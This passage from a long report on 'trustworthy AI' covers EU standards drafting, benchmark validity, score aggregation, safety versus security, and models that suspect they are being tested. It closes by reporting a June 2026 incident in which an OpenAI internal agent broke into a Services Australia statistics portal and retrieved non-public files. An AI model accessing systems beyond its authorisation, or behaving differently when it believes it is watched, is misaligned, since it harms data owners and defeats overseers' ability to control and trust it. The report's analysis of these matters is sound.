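The plan to sell trust also assumes that somebody will pay for it. Bareis cites a German study in which users of AI assistants said they valued transparency, but transparency barely made up for a price of €1.99 a month when the alternative was free. If consumers generally behave like this, a company gains more from calling its product trustworthy than from paying to make it so. Hospitals may be more willing to pay, because they have to answer for what happens to their patients.

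### Whether the motive matters

A standard adopted for selfish reasons can still be useful. If the hope of winning contracts leads a developer to publish every urgent case its triage system missed, hospitals still get the list. This fits Hawley's view that someone who meets their commitments is trustworthy, whatever their motive.

Metzinger himself called the guidelines the best in the world on the subject. He repeated this to Times Higher Education but also called them "strongly industry-dominated" and short on concrete recommendations. Krüger and Wilson think efforts to build trust are laudable when they respond to widespread public concerns. *Mapping the Stony Road toward Trustworthy AI* records the same divide among readers of the guidelines, some of whom see them as an important step forward and others as a distraction from real regulation. They could be both, since useful guidelines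 can still take up time that lawmakers might have spent on something better.

A developer's motives matter most where nobody is checking its work. A developer that wants contracts will do well on whatever figures hospitals ask for. If hospitals ask only for the overall share of missed cases, it has little reason to find out how well the system works for patients who need an interpreter, while a developer that cared about patients might check anyway. The more a developer acts from self-interest, the more it matters what the standard requires and who wrote it.

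Another reply to the critics is that a public promise gives them something to hold the promiser to. Bareis, quoting earlier work with Christian Katzenbach, writes that governments that make bold promises are "on the spot to deliver". The same could be true of companies, provided someone can tell when they have broken a promise. A nurse can count cases to check a developer's promise to miss fewer than 5 in 100 urgent patients, but nobody can prove that the developer broke a promise to be "trustworthy". The term is vague enough for everyone to sign up to, and that vagueness also protects those who don't live up to it.

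Companies can also have duties that do not depend on what they promise. In *The Legal Life of Trust*, Angel (2026) notes that privacy scholars have long wanted to impose fiduciary duties on companies that hold people's data. A fiduciary, such as a lawyer or the trustee of an estate, has to put someone else's interests first. Angel calls trust the "master concept" of digital governance and asks what is lost with "trustworthy AI". One possible loss is attention to what the stronger party owes the weaker one, because a product can meet every official list of criteria for trustworthiness without its maker owing the user anything specific.

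### Who writes the standards

Joint Technical Committee 21 of CEN and CENELEC drafts the harmonised standards for the AI Act. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the work. It wanted the minutes made public, along with the experts' employers and the clients that any consultants represent.

When Anjinho asked how many of the committee's members come from industry, the European Commission replied in February 2026 that it has no official figures. The committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. The Commission cited a 2025 survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

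That is the best available evidence against the complaint, but it is weak. The Commission did not say how many experts answered, and the results are on a platform the public cannot access. The category of "independents" may also include consultants whose clients are technology companies, and the campaigners wanted to know whether it does.

Head counts are also a poor measure of influence. A large company can pay someone to attend every meeting for years. The Commission admits that the length and cost of the process make it hard for smaller organisations to take part. It gives some of them money, including an average of €1.37 million a year to the consumer group ANEC and €366,000 to the European Trade Union Confederation. That money has to cover their work on all standards, not just those for AI. Smaller organisations have gained some influence. ANEC has experts in every working group, and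 an association of small businesses leads the group drafting the risk management standard.

The Commission calls industry's role "central" because the work needs technical expertise and companies are the main users of the standards. It rejected the conflict-of-interest rules that apply to its own expert groups, saying they would shut out AI providers. That is a reasonable argument for letting providers take part, since a standard for triage software would probably be worse if nobody who had built any helped write it. But it is a poor reason not to name them, and on disclosure the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

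The drafting of AI standards is mostly closed to outsiders for now. ETUC tells readers of its AI standards newsletter that all current projects are confidential. According to the European Ombudsman, the Commission told the campaigners that it could not publish the minutes because of data protection and copyright.

The two sides also disagree about the law. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards because they are part of EU law. The Commission argues that a draft is not yet law, so the ruling covers neither drafts nor minutes, and that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. In April 2026 Anjinho noted in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that the court had not decided this point. Anyone can comment on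 a finished draft during a public consultation, but a patients' group that objects to the limit on missed cases would not know whether a doctor, a regulator or a competitor of the developer had proposed it.

Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She also made several suggestions and encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more openness.

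She cleared the Commission, but she did not establish that the committee is balanced. Commission officials do not write the draft standards, but their review is a real check because they can send back a bad draft. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of detail, among other things. The Commission also refused to accept an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for meeting the Act's quality management rules, because it is based on a different idea of risk.

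### Assessors inside the companies

A standard is of little use unless someone checks whether developers follow it, and most developers of high-risk systems will assess themselves. A developer that wanted to offer buyers more assurance could give outside assessors much the same access as its employees.

This would deal with a weakness of ordinary testing, which is that a company usually decides what outsiders see. Someone with an employee's access can read internal discussions and notice problems that nobody had thought to test for. An assessor given this access at the triage developer might find an email from an engineer warning that the system was missing heart attacks in women.

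She would still be in a weaker position than a bank examiner, who works for a public regulator and does not need the bank's permission to examine it. An assessor who depends on a company's permission may hesitate to publish something that would embarrass it, even if the company has never pressured her.

The developer would probably want some control over what the assessor published, and would have a fair case for some limits. Publishing details of an unrepaired security flaw would help attackers, and a short delay would give the company time to fix it. But delay is dangerous when people already rely on the system. If the assessor found that triage software was missing heart attacks, patients could die if she had to wait three months to publish.

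A reader of a redacted report cannot tell whether a missing passage contained a trade secret or a failure. A hospital that read the report before buying the triage system would have to take the developer's word for which it was. Assessors could reduce this problem by stating how many passages the developer removed and why, and whether they agreed with each removal.

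## Measuring trustworthiness

Even an assessor with full access to a company cannot observe trustworthiness directly. She has to infer it from evidence such as error rates, system logs and how the company dealt with its last complaint. The reliability of her conclusion depends on how well that evidence indicates trustworthiness.

### Inferring what nobody can observe

Social scientists have the same difficulty with intelligence and social class, which they call *constructs*. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought social scientists' methods to computing. It begins with height, because even measuring with a ruler involves assumptions. If each reading is the true height plus a random error, the average of many readings will approach the true height. But averaging the heights on thousands of dating profiles would still give the wrong answer, because both men and women exaggerate,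 men more often and by more.

A construct can't be observed directly, so the researcher also has to choose something observable to stand in for it. Many US school districts judge teachers' effectiveness by changes in their students' test scores. The makers of COMPAS, which estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, count a new arrest within two years as reoffending, although arrests depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. In Britain, Human Rights Watch found that the Universal Credit benefits system could count two monthly salaries of £1,000, paid on 30 March and 29 April, as £2,000 in a single month, causing the person to lose benefits.

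Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms people attribute to unfair software come from mismatches between a construct and its measure, and that researchers overlook these mismatches when they treat the two as the same thing. A hospital would make this mistake if it equated the trustworthiness of its triage system with the share of urgent patients the system identifies. It would be assuming that nothing else matters to trustworthiness and that its records correctly show who was urgent.

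*Construct validity* is the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it is meant to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) summarises the kinds of evidence for construct validity that Jacobs and Wallach describe, and their test of whether a measure is stable. The table applies most of these to an imaginary index that scores triage systems for trustworthiness.

| Evidence | What it requires | For the index |
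|---|---|---|
| **Content validity** | The measure covers every relevant aspect of the construct. | An index of missed cases alone would fail, because it leaves out privacy. |
| **Convergent validity** | It agrees with other measures of the same construct. | Systems with high scores also do well in independent audits. |
| **Discriminant validity** | It does not mainly follow some other construct. | Scores do not simply rise with the amount of paperwork a developer can afford. |
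| **Predictive validity** | It predicts related things that people can observe. | Hospitals with high-scoring systems miss fewer heart attacks the following year. |
| **Hypothesis validity** | Its results support what people already know. | Scores fall when a hospital uses an adult system on children. |
| **Test-retest reliability** | It gives stable results over time. | The same version gets about the same score in March and April. |

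These checks can begin only after someone decides what the index should capture. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) recounts an argument by Wallach and others that researchers must turn a loose concept, which people understand in different ways, into an explicit one before they can design a test and find out whether it works.

Trustworthiness is hard to measure when people disagree about what it means. Jacobs and Wallach call fairness "essentially contested". On their view, competing fairness formulas, such as equal error rates and equally accurate flags, express different values rather than measuring the same thing more or less well. They think people should argue about those values openly instead of in mathematics that the people affected may be unable to follow. The same goes for trustworthiness. If two indices rank the same triage systems differently, one team may have measured badly, in which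 case better data would help. But if the teams mean different things by "trustworthiness", more data won't resolve their disagreement.

### Asking users and testing systems

A hospital needs different methods to measure how trustworthy its nurses think the triage system is and how trustworthy it actually is.

Researchers usually measure perceived trustworthiness with questionnaires, in which people rate their agreement with statements about a system. They also observe reliance, often by counting how many of a person's answers match the system's. Counting matches can greatly overstate reliance. For example, a nurse who never looks at the system's answers might sort patients into urgent and non-urgent correctly 85% of the time, while the system is right 90% of the time. If her errors are unrelated to the system's, they will both be right about 76.5% of patients and both wrong about 1.5%, so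 they will agree on 78%. A researcher who looked only at agreement might conclude that she relies heavily on the system.

A better experiment would have the nurse record her own judgement, show her the flag, and then ask for her final decision. The researcher could count how often she changes her mind, separately for correct and incorrect flags. She is relying on the system well if she gives way to most of the correct flags and few of the incorrect ones, but just obeying it if she gives way to both equally often.

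To measure an AI system's trustworthiness, assessors have to test the software and audit the organisations behind it, perhaps with inside access. Questionnaires and people's reliance on the system cannot establish that it deserves trust.

Some characteristics are easier to test than others. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 183 publications on six requirements. It found that technical requirements such as accuracy have established metrics, but human-centred ones often require judgements about ethics, law and culture.

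Even the technical requirements involve choices. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that robustness can only be tested once someone specifies which aspect of performance should stay stable and which disturbances it should withstand. The triage system might keep catching heart attacks when nurses misspell symptoms but start missing them when the hospital replaces its blood pressure monitors. Whether it is judged robust depends on which of these the tester tried. RAi UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from a British research programme, calls the concepts "nebulous" and attributes inconsistent evaluation to the lack of accepted definitions.

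### What researchers have measured

In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined how researchers at AIES and FAccT, two leading AI ethics conferences, deal with these problems. They screened 235 papers from 2018 to 2025 that contained the word "trustworthiness" and kept the 43 that did more than mention it.

They sorted the definitions in those papers into seven themes. Six are based on subject: transparency; audits and benchmarks; performance reliable enough to justify relying on a system; ethics and fairness; regulation and wider effects on society; and people's tendency to treat software as if it were human. The seventh covers papers that adopt existing definitions, such as NIST's or the model of ability, benevolence and integrity from Mayer and colleagues.

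Transparency comes up in 21 of the 43 papers, accountability and explainability in 12 each, and reliability and safety in only 3 each. This is almost the opposite of AI research in general, where reliability comes up far more often than accountability. The people who write most about whether AI deserves trust therefore seem to pay little attention to how well it works, which engineers study without calling it trustworthiness.

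Mehrotra and colleagues also found that researchers often conflate trust with trustworthiness. Studies use questionnaires and measures of reliance to find out what people feel or do, and technical metrics to find out what a system can do, but little theory connects the two.

Of the 43 papers in the review, 34 contain no explicit verification or validation. Verification here means objective evidence that a system has the characteristics in question, and validation means the same under real conditions of use. The figure is partly unfair, because about a third of the 43 papers are about what trustworthiness ought to be and may have had nothing to verify. But even if all of those are among the 34, around 20 of the remaining 29 or so still contain no explicit verification or validation.

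In another respect the figure is too high, because five of the nine papers that verified or validated something used surveys. One was an experiment with 300 participants on how people gain, lose and regain trust while making decisions with AI. It may be a good study of trust, but people's answers about a system are not objective evidence about the system. By counting these surveys, the review to some extent mixes up trust and trustworthiness, which it criticises others for doing.

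Some researchers want developers to give users honest signs of how trustworthy a product is. Mehrotra and colleagues doubt that developers will do so. When users trust a product too much, an honest sign would have to lower their trust, and a company that depends on sales has little reason to provide one.

### Benchmarks in several parts

Researchers mostly test language models with benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A trustworthiness benchmark combines several of these. Its makers choose a list of characteristics, collect items for each, give every model the same items, and report a score for each characteristic.

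*From Interpretability to Control* (2026) describes two influential early benchmarks. DecodingTrust (2023) tested OpenAI's GPT models for toxicity, stereotypes, resistance to hostile inputs, performance on unfamiliar kinds of data, privacy, machine ethics and fairness. TrustLLM (2024) covered a slightly different list, including truthfulness, transparency and accountability. It compared more than a dozen models and found systematic gaps between developers' stated goals and their models' behavior.

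Many newer benchmarks are for particular uses or types of model. *TrustMH-Bench* (2026) scores models on eight characteristics that matter in mental health, including whether they recognise a crisis and avoid telling users what they want to hear. No model did well on all eight. General-purpose models did well on a broad range of tasks but were weak on robustness, ethics and avoiding flattery. Models built for mental health could hold a decent conversation but struggled with tasks that required specialist knowledge, carried serious risk or tested whether they would keep within proper limits.

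*TrustLDM* (2026) tests safety, privacy and fairness in language diffusion models, which refine a whole passage at once instead of writing it word by word. For fairness, a model reads 200 personal records, balanced by gender, and predicts whether each person earns more than $50,000 a year. The researchers then look at how its errors are distributed. With a sample this small, if a model were wrong about a fifth of the people, a gap of up to 11 percentage points between its error rates for women and men could easily be chance.

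Benchmarks may also use the same label for different things. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a common scheme for language models, AI agents and systems that handle several kinds of data. It counts resistance to attack as part of safety and limits robustness to things like repeated questions and changes in the data. DecodingTrust counted resistance to hostile inputs as part of robustness, so a model vulnerable to attack would lose points for safety in one scheme and for robustness in the other. The proposed framework also includes checks for contamination, which occurs when test questions are in a model's training data and the model may be remembering the answers.

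### Whether the benchmarks are valid

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. While 78% of the benchmarks included a definition of what they measured, nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, so many published rankings may include differences as uncertain as an 11-point gap on 200 records.

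About 53% of the papers offered some evidence of construct validity. A benchmark without such evidence may still be valid, so *The Benchmark Trap* goes too far when it concludes from the review that many benchmarks are "largely useless". But nobody should rely on a benchmark until someone has tested its validity.

Desai, Truong and colleagues, including Jacobs and Wallach, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks for *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026). They set aside eight benchmarks that gave unusable rankings and compared how the others ranked the models. If two benchmarks both measure bias, a model that does well on one should usually do well on the other. But benchmarks meant to measure the same thing, whether bias, refusal of harmful requests or detection of unsafe content, often gave rankings that had little relation to one another, and some rankings were partly reversed.

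A benchmark's form sometimes mattered more than its subject. Benchmarks that use another language model to grade answers tended to rank models similarly, whatever the benchmarks were supposed to measure. In bias benchmarks that score race and gender separately, those two scores agreed more closely with each other than gender scores from different benchmarks did.

BBQ is often the only bias benchmark companies report when they release a commercial model, but its accuracy score seems to measure reasoning more than bias. In a typical item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may have absorbed a stereotype, or it may just reason badly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to rankings on other bias benchmarks.

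DecodingTrust's fairness test also gave odd results. Like *TrustLDM*, it asks a model to predict who earns more than $50,000, but it scores the gap between predictions for different groups. Models that knew more about the world tended to do worse. Desai and colleagues suggest these models may have learned how unequal incomes really are, and so predicted larger gaps. *TrustLDM* measures errors instead, which may avoid the problem, but its makers would have to compare it with other tests to find out.

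Some safety benchmarks may be good despite these results. Good tests of bias could disagree because bias may be several different things. Tests of *over-refusal*, which penalise models for refusing harmless requests, also worked as their makers intended. They ranked models in nearly the opposite order to tests of whether models refuse harmful requests. A developer who reported only the tests of harmful requests could make an overcautious model look excellent.

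Trustworthiness as a whole may be a construct whose parts need not agree. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score, which sums up a newborn baby's condition from five signs, such as heart rate and breathing. The total can be useful even if the signs do not rise and fall together. Likewise, a triage system can be accurate without being private. But there is a clear reason to add the Apgar signs together, which is to show quickly whether a baby needs help. People who add up an AI system's characteristics also need a reason for doing so.

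### One score or several

Suppose a hospital tests two triage systems on three characteristics, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| **Security** | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| **Privacy** | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| **Average** | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| **Lowest score** | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| **Geometric mean** | 0.62 | 0.65 |

System A ranks higher by average score, and System B ranks higher by lowest score, which is the rule that NIST's remark about the weakest characteristics suggests. The geometric mean, which is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, is a compromise. One very low score reduces it sharply, but the other two still affect the result. Here System B's geometric mean is slightly higher.

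The hospital could keep the average but give privacy more weight. If privacy has weight w and the other two characteristics share the rest, System A scores 0.9 − 0.6w, while System B scores 0.65 whatever the weights are. System A scores higher if w is less than 5/12, or about 42%. The hospital cannot determine from the test results whether privacy deserves 30% of the weight or 50%.

The result also depends on the scale each test uses. A different privacy test might give System A 0.20 and System B 0.75. B would still be better on privacy, but it would now have the higher average as well, by 0.68 to 0.67. The lowest-score rule has the same problem, because it assumes that 0.3 for privacy is worse than 0.65 for accuracy. If the privacy test were so hard that no system scored above 0.4, privacy would probably decide every comparison.

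Published results show the same reversal. *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (2026) scores small language models and pruned models (those with some internal connections removed) on ethics, privacy, robustness and fairness. Its overall score is a plain average. Google's Gemma-1.1-7B gets 63.99% and the best pruned model gets 61.41%. But Gemma's lowest score is 44.73%, for fairness, while the pruned model's is 52.70%, for privacy, so ranking them by lowest score would reverse their order.

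The four characteristics also had unequal influence on the overall score, even though they were weighted equally. Among the five pruned models, the ethics scores differ by about 8 points and the fairness scores by about 30, so the overall ranking matches the fairness ranking exactly. A reader who saw only the overall scores would not know how closely they follow fairness.

Mehrotra and colleagues see no correct way to combine such scores, because there is no ground truth about how much a given level of performance or explainability contributes to trustworthiness. They want developers who publish a combined score to explain why they chose those characteristics and how they weighted them. A combined score can still help a buyer narrow forty products to five, but the hospital should base its final choice on the separate scores and the minimum it has set for each.

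### Consistency and test awareness

Language models can give different answers to the same question, so a test that asks each question only once can miss inconsistency. Small changes in wording can also affect their answers, so Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmarks include variations of the same item.

A single score can therefore describe two different triage models. Suppose two models each rate 97 of every 100 urgent patients correctly. One always misses the same three patients, perhaps because they describe chest pain in an unusual way. The other has a 3% chance of missing any given patient on each run. If both models ran five times on the same 100 patients, the predictable model would be right all five times for 97 of them. The erratic one would be right all five times for about 86, because 0.97 to the fifth power is about 0.86.

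The erratic model is not necessarily worse for patients. Nurses can learn which patients the predictable model misses and check them by hand, which they cannot do when the errors are random. But the hospital could run the erratic model three times and act on any flag. It would then miss only about one urgent patient in 37,000, though it would raise more false alarms. Running the predictable model again would only repeat its mistakes. The hospital therefore needs to know which kind of model it has, and it has to run the model more than once to find out.

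A language model may also suspect that it is being tested, perhaps because the patients in the test seem invented. Suspicion does not necessarily change its behaviour, just as a person who notices an examiner may carry on as before, but it makes the test weaker evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use. Testers could compare the model's behaviour when it writes that it suspects a test and when it does not, but if it did so nearly every time, they would have few cases without stated suspicion to compare. A model may also have suspicions that it does not write down.

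The worry applies to the hospital's AI agent, which checks the flags every Monday and reports on its own work, but not to simple triage software. More realistic tests would help, and most current benchmarks could be much better. But the hospital would still need good logs to compare the agent's reports with what it did on ordinary Mondays.

### Europe's "AI trustworthiness framework"

The first part of the draft European standard prEN 18229, the "AI trustworthiness framework", covers logs. The original plan was much broader. StandICT.eu's *Improving the trustworthiness of AI systems with a harmonized standard* describes a document with terminology, general requirements for trustworthy AI, and a method for adapting them to particular industries and groups of people. It would refer readers to more detailed standards on robustness, accuracy, data, transparency, human oversight, logging and cybersecurity.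 National experts received a working draft on 12 November 2024, according to StandICT.eu's *Provide comments on WD prEN AI Trustworthiness Framework* (2024).

The drafters later divided the framework in two. CEN-CENELEC titled Part 1 "Logging, transparency and human oversight", and Part 2 was to cover accuracy and robustness. In December 2025, Spain's AI agency, AESIA, still used that title for Part 1 in its *Human oversight guideline* (2025). By May 2026, Part 1 covered only logging. The framework now has five parts, and a July list in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) gives transparency and human oversight parts of their own.

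| Part | Subject | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Logging | Draft of May 2026, with publication planned for May 2027 |
| **2** | Transparency | English draft listed for January 2027 |
| **3** | Human oversight | Draft published in Germany on 7 August 2026, with comments until 7 October |
| **4** | Accuracy | German project opened on 4 August 2026 |
| **5** | Robustness | German project opened on 4 August 2026 |

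Official descriptions are out of date. DIN, the German standards institute, still says on its page for Part 1 that CEN-CENELEC's draft will address "foundational aspects and characteristics of trustworthiness". Its page for Part 2 has the old title, "Accuracy and robustness", above a summary about transparency.

Europe's AI trustworthiness framework, which CEN-CENELEC is drafting, will not define trustworthiness unless the drafters add a definition. The May 2026 draft of Part 1 covers only "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance for logging of AI systems". Its definitions clause has 26 entries, including "provider", "event", "traceability" and "harm", but none for "trustworthiness". Part 3 is unlikely to define it, because CEN-CENELEC's table of contents groups that part's terms under the AI Act, AI systems, risk and quality management, and human oversight. The planned scope of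 Part 4 includes terminology for accuracy.

The parts may be more useful because they are narrow. Part 1 requires a system to record events automatically, so that an authority can later reconstruct how it was working and check whether it stayed within its intended purpose. An event can be a drop in accuracy or a change in the quality of the data. It can also be an expected change that fails to happen, as when a patient's blood pressure falls sharply but a triage system leaves her urgency score the same. An inspector can check whether the system logs such a case.

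Part 3 includes a section on testing for automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. It also deals with functions that let a person disregard, override or reverse an output. Both involve the nurse as well as the software, so testing the software alone would not cover them.

But the drafters seem to have dropped the method for adapting requirements to particular settings, at least from Part 1. *Lost in Vagueness* argues that people testing robustness need this kind of detail, and found in 2025 that the planned standards did not yet provide it. Accuracy and robustness are the parts furthest from completion, although the drafters had done some work on both under the old Part 2.

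Until those parts are ready, the framework's name could mislead buyers. A triage system that missed half of all heart attacks could meet the requirements of Part 1 if it kept proper logs. Its developer could then truthfully tell a hospital that the product followed part of the European AI trustworthiness framework, and the hospital would not know which part unless it asked.

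## Trustworthiness, safety and security compared

A hospital that finds the word "trustworthy" unhelpful could ask instead whether its triage system is safe and whether it is secure. Engineers have long used both terms and have established ways to test for both properties. But experts disagree about how safety differs from security, and "AI safety" also names a research field with wider aims than stopping one product from hurting people.

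### Accidents and attacks

NIST defines a safe AI system as one that does not endanger human life, health, property or the environment "under defined conditions". A claim that a system is safe therefore applies only to those conditions. The triage system might be safe in a department where nurses read its flags within a minute, but dangerous in one where nobody looks at the screen all night.

In NIST's framework, security means protecting a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability against unauthorised access and use. For the hospital, this means that outsiders cannot read patients' records, change their urgency scores or shut the system down. Common threats include poisoned training data, inputs designed to mislead the model, and theft of the model.

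NIST therefore defines safety by what is endangered and security by how a threat enters the system. If an intruder lowers the urgency score of a man having a heart attack, both safety and security fail.

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish safety from security by intent. By their definition, a safe system avoids causing *unintended* harm to individuals, environments or institutions, and a secure one withstands *intentional* attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. They explain the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob. To guard against noise on the line, Alice can add a checksum, a short number calculated from the message. Bob repeats the calculation, and if he gets a different number, he knows that the message changed on the way. A checksum doesn't protect against Eve, who intercepts the message, alters it and calculates a new checksum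 to match. To guard against her, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key known only to her and Bob. A hospital that sends blood pressure readings to its triage system has to guard against both accidental errors and deliberate tampering.

Accidents and attacks also require different evidence. Suppose testers run the triage system on 3,000 ordinary patients and it never crashes. If its true crash rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no crashes would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%, so the testers can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. But an attacker does not choose inputs at random. If one odd string of characters in the notes field crashes the system, a nurse might type it by accident once in twenty years, while someone who knows about it could type it every night.

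Intent does not cleanly separate safety from security. Suppose patients learn that the triage system gives higher priority to "crushing" chest pain than to "bad" chest pain, and one of them says "crushing" to see a doctor sooner. She is deliberately exploiting a weakness, as an attacker would, but she is hardly malicious, and the remedy is probably better training data rather than tighter security.

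Lin and colleagues accept that each kind of failure can cause the other. For example, an emergency stop is a safety feature, but it is useless if an intruder can disable it. The two aims can also conflict. Training a model to resist attacks may make it less accurate or less fair on ordinary inputs. Being open about how the model works helps attackers as well as people looking for faults.

### AI safety as a field of research

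Lin and colleagues trace the field called "AI safety" to discussions from the mid-2000s about AI that might one day match or surpass human intelligence. The field mainly aimed to prevent a catastrophe by keeping such systems beneficial and under human control. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, brought the field closer to existing technology. It dealt with accidents in machine learning and treated attacks as a separate but related subject, whereas the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 counted malicious use as a safety problem. A company that says it works on "AI safety" may therefore be studying accidents, malicious use or the risk of human extinction.

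Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, object to treating existential risk, roughly the risk that AI destroys humanity or its future, as the whole of the field. They worry that this puts off researchers who approach safety differently, misleads the public, and turns people who doubt forecasts of existential risk against safety measures in general. To find out what researchers work on, they screened 2,783 papers and kept 383. Of the eight types of risk they identified, the most common was noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training examples. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which includes AI agents resisting human correction.

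Their method favours that result. They searched for "robust" as well as "safe" and "align", so papers on noisy data were bound to turn up. They acknowledge leaving out online forums where people discuss advanced AI, and their search ended in November 2023. The review is good evidence that many people work on AI safety without thinking about human extinction, but weak evidence about how much attention each risk gets today.

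### What counts as failure, and for whom

| | Safety | Security | Trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What counts as failure** | The system endangers people, property or the environment. | Someone gets past the protections. | The trustee does not deserve trust for the task in question. |
| **Who is wronged** | People who come to harm that someone should have prevented | The system's owners, and people whose data or care depends on it | People who depend on the trustee, and on wider definitions everyone it affects |
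| **What evidence settles it** | Tests under stated conditions, and records of accidents | Deliberate attempts to break in | Both of these, together with evidence about fairness, privacy and the conduct of those responsible |
| **Who studies it** | Safety engineers, machine-learning researchers and people concerned about advanced AI | Cybersecurity specialists and cryptographers | Philosophers, lawyers, social scientists and some computer scientists |

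A safety failure can occur without anyone having done wrong. If a rare heart condition looks exactly like indigestion, a triage system may send a patient home to die even though no one was careless. The victim also doesn't need any relationship with the system. A driver hit by a robotaxi is harmed whether or not she ever trusted it. Trustworthiness concerns what a trustee owes someone, or at least what that person can reasonably count on, so the patient's death could raise different questions if the developer had promised that the system would detect the condition.

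In *The terminology of AI regulation*, Coleman, Baldridge and Demanuele similarly associate safety with technical standards and measurable results, and trust with relationships and context.

But Coleman and colleagues also distinguish technical safety from people's experience of safety. When airports introduced full-body scanners to make flying safer, many passengers objected to the intrusion on their privacy. Other intrusive searches fell disproportionately on marginalised groups. If these experiences count as failures of safety, the term covers much of what others include in trustworthiness, and accident statistics alone cannot establish whether something is safe.

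Security testing can prove that a system has a weakness but not that it has none, because testers who fail to break in may have lacked the time or skill to find one. Conclusions about trustworthiness are even harder to reach, because people disagree about what to measure and how to combine the results.

The research communities overlap more than they appear to in the table. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh mapped which terms occur together in papers on AI safety, and the largest group of terms included trust and accountability. Another group covered attacks and defences, which a cybersecurity specialist might class as cybersecurity.

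### Three arrangements

NIST lists safety and security among its seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. A triage system can therefore be safe and secure but still not be trustworthy, because nobody can explain why it flags a case. NIST doesn't treat the characteristics as equal, since it wants organisations to deal most urgently with risks of death or serious injury.

Lin and colleagues also treat trustworthy AI as the larger aim, but they build it from safety and security alone. They therefore place bias under safety, for example, and the privacy of patients' data under security. Their scheme is simpler than NIST's, but it makes "safety" very broad.

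Other documents put the three words side by side. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, was about the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development and use of AI. On NIST's definitions, safety and security are parts of trustworthiness, so the phrase lists two parts alongside the whole. The phrase makes more sense if "trustworthy" covers whatever safety and security leave out, such as fairness or accountability. But the order also used "safety" broadly. Coleman and colleagues point out that it used "AI safety" in connection with harms ranging from intellectual property violations to nuclear threats.

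The arrangement can affect who deals with a complaint. If a hospital's contract requires software to be "safe, secure and trustworthy" and the software discriminates, a lawyer who follows Lin and colleagues will call it unsafe, while one who follows NIST will first consider the word "trustworthy". If the contract penalizes only unsafe products, the supplier has a reason to prefer NIST's arrangement.

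### Secure but unfair, safe but unused

If nobody has ever broken into the triage system but it misses twice as many heart attacks in women as in men, it is secure but unfair, a combination that NIST calls undesirable. It is also unsafe for women, since a missed heart attack endangers life, so a good safety test with separate figures for each sex would have found the problem.

A milder example separates fairness from safety. Suppose the system makes patients who need an interpreter wait 40 minutes longer than others for treatment of a sprained wrist, and the delay doesn't damage anyone's health. Neither a safety engineer using NIST's definition nor a security specialist would have anything to report, but the hospital is treating those patients unjustly. Lin and colleagues could call this a safety failure because it comes from bias. They would then have to count lost time and unequal treatment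 as harm, and someone would need to compare waiting times as well as injuries.

Suppose a hospital buys a triage system and never switches it on. The system would endanger no one, have no accidents on its record, and be hard to attack. It would still fall short of NIST's base requirement, validity and reliability, because it would not have shown that it can sort patients.

The triage software may still deserve trust. It might work very well if the hospital used it, just as a new climbing rope can be sound before anyone uses it. But its accident record is no evidence either way. The record also leaves out the patients the software could have helped. If it would have caught ten urgent cases a year that the nurses missed, leaving it off made the hospital less safe, even though it made the software look safe.

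### The Medicare breach

An incident in Australia in June 2026 is harder to classify. OpenAI had asked an internal AI agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the events using emails and text messages that a minister later tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried to get non-public data from a national health institute and failed. It then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare, and retrieved public and non-public files.

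OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of past agent runs. It did not tell Services Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an address the agency keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the email the next day and confirmed the weakness in the portal on 15 September. The prime minister's office did not hear about the incident until nine days after the email.

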